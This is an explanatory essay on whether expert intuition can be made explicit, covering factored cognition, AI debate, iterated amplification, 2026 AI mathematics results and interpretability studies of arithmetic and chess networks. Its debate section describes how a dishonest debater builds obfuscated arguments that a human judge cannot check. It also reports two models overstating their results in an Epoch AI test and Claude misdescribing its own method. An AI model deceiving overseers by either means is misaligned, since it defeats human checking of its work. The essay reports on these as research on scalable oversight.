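This is plausible, but the experiment gives it only modest support. No people rated the generated texts, so nobody knows which favourites were better. Some of the difference also comes from the experiment's design, because the full model can use both the criterion scores and what it learned, while the criteria have only the scores. The researchers only selected among finished texts, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model is trained to satisfy the criteria, which is where Goodhart's law would be most worrying.

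### Is the gap tacit knowledge?

The researchers measure how much a trained model predicts beyond the criteria they found. They do not claim to have shown that this extra predictive power is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. They say only that they have ruled out other explanations, though some of those remain partly open.

Popularity depends on more than quality. Information about when each story appeared scored 0.829 at predicting success in upvotes, higher than the full model. A model that reads the text might pick up traces of that timing. Comparing only stories posted at similar points in a thread shrank the gap by about 30%, and a stricter correction cut it from 0.097 to 0.037.

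They also tried removing from the full model's scores everything statistically related to a long list of incidental factors, such as length and topic. The full model then beat the criteria on only three of 13 tasks, one of them narrowly. They consider this test too harsh because it also removes real quality that goes with an incidental factor, since a story may be better because it is longer. That seems fair, but it leaves the gap uncertain on the other ten tasks.

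When groups judge by different standards, their judgment can seem harder to put into words than it is. In one task, predictors had to identify posts that moderators had removed from four Reddit communities. Criteria with a single set of weights for all four communities scored 0.606, far below the full model's 0.889. With the same criteria but separate weights for each community, the scores rose to between 0.696 and 0.837. The moderators' standards were fairly easy to state but differed between communities. Separate weights did not help on eight other tasks, so differences between groups explain only some of the gaps.

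The gap could also understate how much people know but can't put into words, because it includes only what the full model learned. That model scored 0.777 at predicting which papers a machine-learning conference accepted. The average recommendation from half of a paper's reviewers scored 0.881, though those reviewers also influenced the decision.

### Could better criteria close it?

Better criteria close a good part of the gap. On the 13 tasks where Spangher and colleagues could make the comparison, their own criteria left an average gap of 38%. Adding the other methods' criteria and an allowance for undiscovered ones reduced it to 21%. The gap disappeared for the BBC's most-read articles and almost disappeared for comments that led an agency to change a rule. For short stories, 27% remained.

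Using a better language model to score the criteria would probably help less. On two tasks, combining the scores of seven models added about half a point. Rewriting the instructions to suit each model added at most five points, and only for peer review.

A more serious limitation is that the model is given one text at a time, so it cannot judge whether an idea is fresh. It labeled 99% of jokes cheap or overused. The researchers therefore gave the criteria-based predictor some information about how similar texts had fared. This closed 46% of the gap for citations but did not narrow it for jokes. Knowing a field's other work seems to matter much more for some judgments than for others.

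In the most revealing test, a language model that did not know how popular each story had been wrote a 60-word description to replace it. A model trained on these descriptions kept 77% of the full model's advantage over the criteria. In a smaller trial, descriptions without any evaluative language worked about as well. So most of what the criteria missed can be put into words, at least for one story at a time. Nobody has managed to state a general rule for turning such a description into a verdict, though the trained model learned to do so without being given one.

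People might still be able to state more of that rule, since no expert in any of the seven fields wrote criteria for the study. The nurses in newborn intensive care described the signs of infection they were using only after close questioning, and an automated search through existing texts and rubrics might have missed some of those signs. Spangher and colleagues suggest such interviews as future work.

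## Can a flash of insight be rebuilt from small explicit steps?

One way to make an expert's judgment explicit is to interview the expert. Another is to try to reach the same answer without them, through many small steps that an ordinary person could take. This is the idea behind factored cognition, the proposal that people or machines can split hard thinking into many small, mostly independent questions. If this worked even for problems that seem to need a flash of insight, it would matter much less that people who have such flashes can't explain them.

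*Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a non-profit that studied the idea, describes a thought experiment in which the reader has 100 assistants and 15 minutes to work on a problem. The assistants are as capable as the reader and also get 15 minutes each, but their answers arrive instantly. If each assistant has 100 assistants too, these 10,101 people together put about 2,500 hours into the problem, though nobody spends more than 15 minutes on it.

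The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) took this to its limit in *Humans Consulting HCH*. He describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hugh has to pass on easier questions than the one he received, because otherwise each copy could pass on the same question and none would work on it.

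A reader asked Christiano what he would expect from ten levels of people, if each person had one day and could put ten questions to people at the next level. Christiano guessed that they could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity if they could also refer one another to earlier work, but added that most people were less optimistic. Ten levels would provide over a billion days of thinking, or about three million years. The reader replied that one day isn't enough for a person to become fluent in calculus.

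Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sketch a tree for choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Part of it looks like this:

- Which design is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - Which routes and groups of passengers does each serve well or badly?
    - How many people will travel, and can the busiest sections carry them?
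    - How often will each system run late or break down?
  - Which costs less?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build, and how do these differ?
    - What will maintenance cost over the years?
    - How much disruption will construction cause?
  - What could go wrong with each?

The person who looks up the cost of comparable projects doesn't have to think about passengers. They pass their answer up a level, where someone else combines it with the estimates for maintenance and disruption. The person at the top has to weigh usefulness against cost. They can ask for help with this too, but at every level somebody still has to combine several answers into one in their head.

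### The Ramanujan objection

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, said on a podcast that he considered the hard cases for factored cognition to be geniuses like the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could answer a very difficult problem immediately. When people asked Ramanujan how he did it, he said he had asked himself what the answer should be, saw that it should be a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and had the answer. Shah said this "does not sound very decomposable" and seems to need "magic flashes of intuition".

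The story goes back to a friend of Ramanujan's at Cambridge, P. C. Mahalanobis, who read him a puzzle from a magazine. The houses on a street are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and the street has between 50 and 500 houses. Which house is it? If the house is number *x* and the last house is number *n*, the condition comes to this:

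$$x^2=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad (2n+1)^2-2(2x)^2=1$$

The second form means that (2*n* + 1)/(2*x*) has to be a fraction very close to the square root of 2. A continued fraction, which has fractions repeatedly nested inside one another, produces a series of these approximations: 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408. Every second one, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. Only 577/408 gives a street of the right length, with 288 houses, and the answer is house number 204.

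So the solution breaks into steps that a good school pupil could check. It is harder to break down how Ramanujan saw at once that he needed a continued fraction, but he may simply have recognised the type of equation. This one is a form of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions, and he had worked with continued fractions for years.

Rafael Harth, who has written at length about factored cognition, thinks that intuition isn't a special kind of thinking. People catch a ball without knowing how they work out where it will land, and the answer to 5 × 8 appears in their heads. They don't call either intuition, because catching a ball doesn't seem to need explaining and they could easily explain why 5 × 8 is 40. A mathematician who feels sure that a conjecture is true calls that feeling intuition, but stops calling it that after finding a proof, even though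 the proof isn't what first convinced them. Harth concludes that "intuition" is what people call results they can't explain afterwards, and that all thinking rests on steps hidden from the thinker.

People may well use the word that way, but Shah's objection is about the hidden step itself. Harth calls such a step a primitive, meaning anything the mind does in what seems to the person like one step. A primitive doesn't have to produce an answer. For example, most people given 12 × 17 first think of an easier problem, such as 10 × 17. On this view, Ramanujan differed from other people in having much more powerful primitives.

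### What follows for factored cognition

Harth's account partly supports factored cognition. If he is right, people already think by breaking problems into smaller ones, so the method does not leave out any separate faculty that ordinary thinking relies on.

But it also suggests two serious obstacles. An expert's primitives usually come from talent and years of examples, and nobody can acquire them in 15 minutes or even a day. A project could start by recruiting experts, but its workers would have little chance of developing new primitives.

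The other obstacle is that good questions depend on what someone has already understood. A chess player who has studied several lines may realise that everything turns on the opponent's bishop, and only then know to ask how to deal with it. Harth offers a rough model in which each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction *c* of what they already have. Someone who starts with an understanding of 1 and asks *t* questions ends up with:

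$$f(t)=(1+c)^t$$

If *c* is 0.1, ten questions multiply understanding by 2.6 and a hundred multiply it by nearly 14,000. Someone who thinks alone for decades and gains only a thousandth as much from each question needs about 95,000 questions to catch up with someone who asked a hundred at the original rate. After that, the lone thinker pulls ahead, because a worker with a fixed time limit has to stop. Harth also points out that workers have to put everything they learn into words before passing it on, and may leave out something important.

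The model is only an illustration, since nobody has measured *c* and progress on real problems comes in jumps. A worker could delegate the choice of questions by asking how best to approach the problem, but Harth replies that finding the perfect questions should be about as hard as solving the problem. He is more hopeful about using small steps to check somebody else's argument, because following an argument takes a narrower set of skills than discovering one.

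### Ought's experiments

From September to November 2018, Ought had 103 volunteer programmers work on mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes before handing over their notes and code to someone who had not seen the puzzle. Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, report that the volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. The volunteers spent 48 hours in all, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle. One volunteer working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle.

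The longest chain had 41 people, and it probably failed because a single line of code mishandled the first digit of a number. Nobody could find the mistake in ten minutes. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents and using the whole turn to read them. The same person made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

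This is only weak evidence against factored cognition. The players had little practice, and most of the puzzles got too few turns to show whether the method could have solved them. The players also passed the work from one person to the next in a line, whereas Hugh's copies form a tree. Goldhaber and Evans say there isn't much to conclude about the larger question.

The second experiment tested whether people could check a claim by judging each step of the argument separately. Ought (2020) had an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and make a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with quotations, or with subclaims that each had their own quotations, and a second expert chose quotations against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If they rejected any step, the claim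 counted as false.

There were 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With one layer of evidence the method classified 65% of the claims correctly, and with two layers 69%. But the researchers chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the results, which raised the score to 55% even for claims without evidence. With other cut-offs, the score for two layers fell to 59% or 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. So splitting up the argument seems to have helped a little, though the exact figures are less reliable than they appear.

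The mistakes show what short quotations can miss. To support the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists, the expert quoted phrases from a review that called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The whole review made it clear that they were adults, for example by mentioning that one was a college graduate, but no short quotation did. Another review described a woman's bad luck in a paragraph that was favourable as a whole, though no single sentence in it said much about the film's quality. Ought hoped that larger trees would handle such cases better. Spangher and colleagues likewise found that written criteria missed more when people judged a whole composition.

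Ought does not seem to have published the results of trying this. In a comment under Evans's (2020) *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the researcher Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find nothing more recent. Harth had given Ought an 85% chance of failing a harder test, in which people new to a subject solve a textbook's hardest exercise in turns of at most 30 minutes.

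### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In a related proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges. The debaters narrow their disagreement to one small point, which the judge can decide without reading the whole argument.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested this with people in both roles and ran into what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make a long argument whose conclusion both sides know is wrong, though neither knows which step is at fault. For example, a debater might claim that a very large number has no prime factors because it has none below some number *X* and none above it. The opponent can show with a quick test that the large number must have prime factors, so one of the two statements is false. To say which one, the opponent would need to know something about where the factors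 lie, which can be far harder to find out.

A judge would probably see through this example, but subtler ones came up in debates about physics. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They say that it supports their answer, then repeat the process. If the answer is wrong, about five of ten such subclaims will be false, and the debater can use them together to defend almost anything. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Correct arguments can be just as long, so the judge can't reject every long argument.

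Barnes and Christiano think that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Experts rely on concepts that take experience to acquire, and an argument that avoids those concepts may be enormously longer. Similarly, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be short for an AI but far too long to write out in steps that a person can judge.

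*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes different rules. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims, and a second AI, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a point a person can judge. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw in its own argument is can't tell which estimates are wrong, so on average it does no better than by guessing at random.

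This lets the estimator resist an argument without finding the flaw. Suppose the argument needs 100 subclaims to be true, and the estimator gives each a 99% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. But the estimator could say the same about a correct argument with 100 essential steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove two separate results:

- An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation.
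- An honest prover can always win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion.

An argument can be stable when many separate pieces of evidence support its conclusion, but a long proof in which every step is essential is not stable. The method therefore errs on the side of rejecting good arguments, which is safer than accepting bad ones but makes it less useful. When the prover relies on many pieces of evidence for stability, those pieces must also be independent, and the rules include no check for this.

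Barnes was impressed by the mathematics in Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). But she commented there that it should not change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and that it does not solve the examples she and Christiano had described. That seems right, since those examples include honest arguments that are both long and fragile.

### Solving slowly, then training a model to answer at once

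The other practical problem is size, because a tree with 100 branches at each level soon needs more workers than anyone could hire. Christiano and colleagues propose to avoid this by alternating between two stages, in a scheme they call iterated amplification:

1. A person splits a question into parts, gives the parts to copies of an AI model, and combines the answers.
2. Researchers train the model to give the combined answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
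3. The person uses copies of the improved model to tackle harder questions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can only answer easy questions. Once the model has learned those, the person can use it to help answer slightly harder ones. As Beth Barnes explained on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, the second model imitates a person with a team of first models, so it stands in for a tree two levels deep. Each round adds another level without anyone having to run the whole tree.

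Christiano and colleagues tried this on five small computing tasks. One was to work out where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle many times. If σ(*x*) is the place to which one shuffle moves an item from place *x*, the question splits neatly in two:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x)=\sigma^{k}\big(\sigma^{k}(x)\big)$$

A model that can answer for 16 shuffles can therefore be used twice to answer for 32. The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained on correct answers. They needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while the models trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of those answers. But a program written by the researchers did the splitting, so the experiment shows that the training works, not that people can split up realistic problems.

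AlphaZero's cycle of search and training is similar, but there the rules of chess decide who has won, while here the only standard is how the person combines the answers.

This scheme partly answers Harth's worry about primitives. Training turns a slow series of steps into something the model does in one go, and the person can then build on it. However, the model learns only what the person and earlier copies of the model could work out together, so it can't learn an idea that no series of questions would reach. The finished model also need not keep the steps. Christiano and colleagues expect that it may learn to treat a problem as a whole, because solving the parts separately is often less efficient. In that case explicit reasoning has produced another intuition, and checking it raises the original difficulty again.

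### What do the AI discoveries of 2026 show?

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, took 88 hours to prove that the equations can "blow up", or produce infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. If all the agents ran throughout, their combined running time was about a century.

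This looks like Ought's picture of a vast number of assistants, but we can't tell from the number of agents how they divided the work. They could have split the problem into small questions or made thousands of attempts at the whole. It is also unclear where the main idea came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

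Other results are stronger evidence that AI systems can come up with the central idea. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model, with no human input, found the core of a surprisingly fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic. The algorithm refuted a hypothesis that many other results had relied on. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years on a related conjecture, said the solution belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of the most elegant proofs.

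Machines can now do much of what people attributed to flashes of insight. It is less clear whether small explicit steps are responsible, because each agent brings trained intuition. Ought wanted to know what ordinary people could achieve in 15 minutes each. But using a model that has learned from a large part of the world's written mathematics is more like having another Ramanujan among Ramanujan's assistants. When the model proposes a promising lemma, a smaller result that would help with the main one, nobody has put the calculation behind it into words.

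A computer checked every step of the Navier–Stokes proof, so the finished proof is explicit even if the reasoning that led to it was not. Similarly, anyone can check the answer to the house puzzle without Ramanujan's gift.

The evidence so far suggests that AI systems don't succeed in mathematics mainly by trying huge numbers of cases until one disproves a conjecture, which would take little insight. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a writer who goes by djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the past decade. These figures don't show how the systems found their proofs, and a proof can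 also come from trying many approaches.

AI systems have done much worse at inventing methods for AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that AI can invent such methods.

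A likely reason for the difference is feedback. An agent can use a program to find out within moments that a step in a proof fails, while someone testing a training method has to run expensive experiments whose results may be ambiguous. Kahneman and Klein would expect intuition to develop more slowly in the second case. But Epoch AI tested only one invention and gave its models far fewer resources than OpenAI's 10,000 agents had, so the gap may be due as much to the size of the effort as to the kind of problem.

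Neither result shows how much the small steps contribute. To measure that, researchers could compare one model working on a whole problem with a team of its copies that each see only one part, giving the team and the single model the same total computation. Splitting up the problems would explain some of the team's success if it solved problems that the single model could not. If the single model did just as well, the success would come mostly from what the model had learned in training.

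## What step-by-step mechanisms have been found inside trained networks?

Much of what a network learns is hidden in its weights, but researchers have recovered some of it as a series of steps. They have done this almost completely for one very small network and partly for some bigger ones.

### Four tools for looking inside a network

A probe is a simple formula that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. To test whether a chess network represents king safety, a researcher might record its activations on thousands of positions, have an ordinary chess program score each position for king safety, and fit a formula that predicts the score from the activations. If the formula is accurate on new positions, and more accurate than one fitted to the raw board, the network has probably calculated something about king safety. But a probe finds only a correlation, so the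 network may not use the result. A powerful probe can also calculate the property itself, so researchers often try the same probe on a network with random weights for comparison.

Interventions test whether a network uses the information in its activations. Ablation, the bluntest kind, sets part of the activations to zero. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the network on two nearly identical inputs, such as a chess position with and then without one pawn, and copies a small part of the activations from the second run into the first. If the output changes, that part carried information about the pawn that the network used. In steering, the researcher adds a pattern to the activations and checks whether the output shifts as expected. An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does, and it may miss a part if another part does the same thing.

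Probes and most interventions require a guess about what to look for. A sparse autoencoder can suggest things nobody thought of. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, probably because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. The autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rebuild each activation *h* from a large stock of features, using only a few at a time. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, gives the quantity that its training minimises:

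$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

Here *ĥ* is the rebuilt activation and *f* lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises using many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The rebuilt activation is never exact. Researchers then guess a name for each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Poupart tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and found features that seemed to track things like threats from a rook. But he picked these examples by hand. When a probe used all the features to pick out positions from good lines of play, only 58% of its picks were right.

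Attribution graphs trace how features lead to an output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build them as follows:

1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what a model's layers compute instead of only describing the activations.
2. They run this imitation on one prompt and add a correction, called an error node, wherever it departs from the original model.
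3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one, by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection.
4. They delete the weakest links, group similar features together and label the groups.

The graph describes the imitation, which could reach the same answer as the original model by a different route, so the researchers test the graph's main links by intervening in the original. The method also doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on at each point. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had to pick which of three dates was the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model chose option B because a feature had marked B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

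### Addition on a clock face

Five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add in this way on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. The input represented each number as a separate symbol, without showing its place on the circle.

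After training, it added two numbers *a* and *b* in four steps:

1. It turned them into the angles *wa* and *wb*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, and stored the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. It combined these to get the sine and cosine of the total angle, *w*(*a* + *b*).
3. It gave each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer.
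4. It repeated this for several values of *k* at once and added up the scores.

The second step relies on a standard identity from trigonometry, along with a similar one for the sine:

$$\cos\big(w(a+b)\big)=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For example, 100 + 20 is 120, which becomes 7 after going once round the clock. If *k* is 1, each hour is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 becomes 318.6 degrees and 20 becomes 63.7 degrees. The angles add up to 382.3 degrees, which points in the same direction as 22.3 degrees, the angle for 7. In the identity, the product of the cosines is 0.332 and the product of the sines is −0.593. Subtracting the sine product from the cosine product gives 0.925, the cosine of 22.3 degrees.

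With only one value of *k*, 7 would score just slightly higher than the neighbouring answer 8 (1 versus 0.998). The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 7 would score 5 and 8 would score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues found this method by noticing regular waves in the weights and activations, then tested it. A formula built from the five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five made the network noticeably worse, and removing everything else from the output reduced its already tiny error by 70%. When they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from simple formulas, the error rose by 3% and the accuracy did not change.

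This explanation is about as complete as any we have for a trained network. It is also relevant to whether sudden insight requires sudden thinking, because the network seemed to learn abruptly. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones for thousands of passes through the training data. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

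Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method the trained network used, they could look for traces of it earlier in training. At each stage, they measured how well the network did using only the five waves, and how much worse it did on the training sums without those waves.

| Passes through the training data | Results on new sums | Changes inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Poor | It memorises the training sums |
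| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still poor | It gradually builds the method based on angles |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Sudden improvement | It sheds the memorised answers |

The training program penalised large weights. The angle method needs smaller weights than a memorised list does, so the penalty steadily pushed the network from memorising to the angle method. Without this penalty or something similar, the late jump did not happen. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that test results did not show the gradual progress because the memorised answers added so much noise that the angle method could not yet produce good results.

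People in Metcalfe and Wiebe's experiments likewise felt no closer to an insight until it arrived. The network doesn't show that human insight builds up in the same way, but it does show that a flat score followed by a jump is weak evidence of a sudden process. (The researchers could not have used their measurements to predict the jump, because they had to know the finished method first.)

Other researchers later found that changing the training settings could lead a network to a different method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that these methods are all variants of one abstract procedure. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how the waves emerge from random starting weights, as those that happen to start with an advantage come to dominate.

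### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Large language models learn arithmetic alongside many other tasks, so their methods may be less tidy. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found two main paths that run in parallel.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". The model outputs 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

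Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by suppressing features in the model itself. Suppressing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as expected if it were adding 9 and 9 in the ones place. But suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91 rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

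When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. This is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5. But carrying makes the tens depend on the units, and the model's estimate of size barely changed when the researchers disrupted the last digit. The model therefore probably did not rely on a carrying step, although the graph leaves out some of the computation and could have missed one.

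Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, but learned to add through whatever weight adjustments gave correct answers. That training did not require its explanations to match its method. Nisbett and Wilson saw a similar mismatch in people.

Researchers broke Claude's method of addition into parts even though Claude misdescribed it. Anyone who had relied on Claude's explanation would have looked for the wrong parts. So an inaccurate self-report is weak evidence that a skill can't be broken into parts, though addition is very different from judging short stories or chess positions.

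The parts also meet the standard that Evans's example suggested, because the same part does the same job in very different judgments. The feature that combines a 6 and a 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements. One measurement began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. The feature was active again when the model had to supply the year for a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The answer is 1995, which is 36 added to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998.

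Lindsey and colleagues summarise other studies of arithmetic in large models, which reached different conclusions. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that such models use a "bag of heuristics", many rough rules that each favour certain answers, instead of one coherent procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent numbers along a spiral and use the clock-face method among other mechanisms. These findings may describe the same computation in different terms. Ameisen and colleagues think that Claude's two paths resemble high-precision and low-precision versions of the clock method, and they also found many of Nikankin's heuristics, linked in a network.

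### From sums to a diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also studied judgments that look more like intuition. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain on the right side of her upper abdomen, and asked Claude which one further symptom to ask about. Claude's answer was disturbed vision. The description never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but its details, mainly the pregnancy and the blood pressure, activated Claude's features for it. Those features activated others for further symptoms of preeclampsia, including disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's answer changed to loss of appetite, which fits gallbladder disease, a rival diagnosis for which Claude also had active features.

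Claude therefore reached its suggestion through an unstated diagnosis, and changing that step changed the answer. A doctor would find the steps familiar, but this was a textbook case. In another case, a man's tiredness and swollen ankles suggested heart failure, and Claude asked about chest pain. That question is excellent for distinguishing heart failure from a blocked artery. However, the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

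Researchers also found evidence of planning. Before Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible last words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were active. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder missed them.

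### Concepts and look-ahead in chess networks

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues could predict many human chess concepts more accurately from the layers of AlphaZero's network than from the board itself, so the network must have been computing something relevant to them. Early in training, its evaluations mostly followed which side had more material, and king safety and piece mobility became important only later. A second training run developed in much the same way.

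The match with human concepts was incomplete, though, and the researchers say that their probes measure only correlation.

Leela's chess network can play strongly without a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used interventions to test whether the network still considers future moves or judges a position only by its general appearance.

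In one puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then gives checkmate from h4. If Leela's network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should store something about the rook move, probably at h4. This is testable because the network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not, and patched or blocked information at different squares. The last column shows how far each effect would lower the probability of the right move if that probability started at 50%.

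| Intervention | Effect | Fall from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the square of the follow-up move, such as h4 | Average over all puzzles | To 13% |
| Patch whichever unrelated square matters most | Average over all puzzles | To 37% |
| Cut one link that carries information from the follow-up square to the first move's square | At least this large in over 10% of puzzles | To 18% |
| Stop the network from working out what the follow-up move would achieve | At least this large in 60% of the longer puzzles | To 18% |

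The link in the third row is one number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, and cutting it had a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 links in its group together. A probe could also predict the square of the follow-up move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

These results are strong evidence that Leela sometimes looks ahead. They come from difficult puzzles that it had solved, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues did not work out the full procedure or test whether the network compares several lines of play. But a player that appears to choose at a glance may still be taking steps, and one of Leela's steps is to represent a future move.

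Finding a step is not enough to predict what the network will do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the chess network Leela would choose at each layer if the later layers did nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles selected by the same rules. Its look-ahead still seemed to work in the puzzles Leela got wrong, since a probe could read the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for the puzzles it solved.

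Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, which Leela usually replaced with a quiet move, so the last few layers seemed to favour safety. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. This suggests that a generally sensible preference for safe moves had overruled the calculation, much like the weakness Anand saw in intuitive players who miss exceptions. However, on a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same steering also solved about a third of those that no layer had got right. Part of the gain may therefore come from making the network more likely to choose risky moves, which helps because puzzles so often call for a sacrifice.

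The steps can also happen at different depths in the same network. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players at a chosen rating. He raised the rating from 700, a beginner's level, to 2500, about grandmaster level, without changing any weights. At each rating he removed the network's 128 attention heads, which pass information between squares, one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the network's score for a move. He then averaged the heads' depths, counting a head more heavily if removing it changed the score more.

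For forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once, this average moved 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper in an eight-layer network. It increased at each of the 18 steps in rating for all four types of piece he tested, and the shift was largest for knights. Quiet moves and blunders also shifted deeper, but by less (0.21 to 0.32 layers for blunders).

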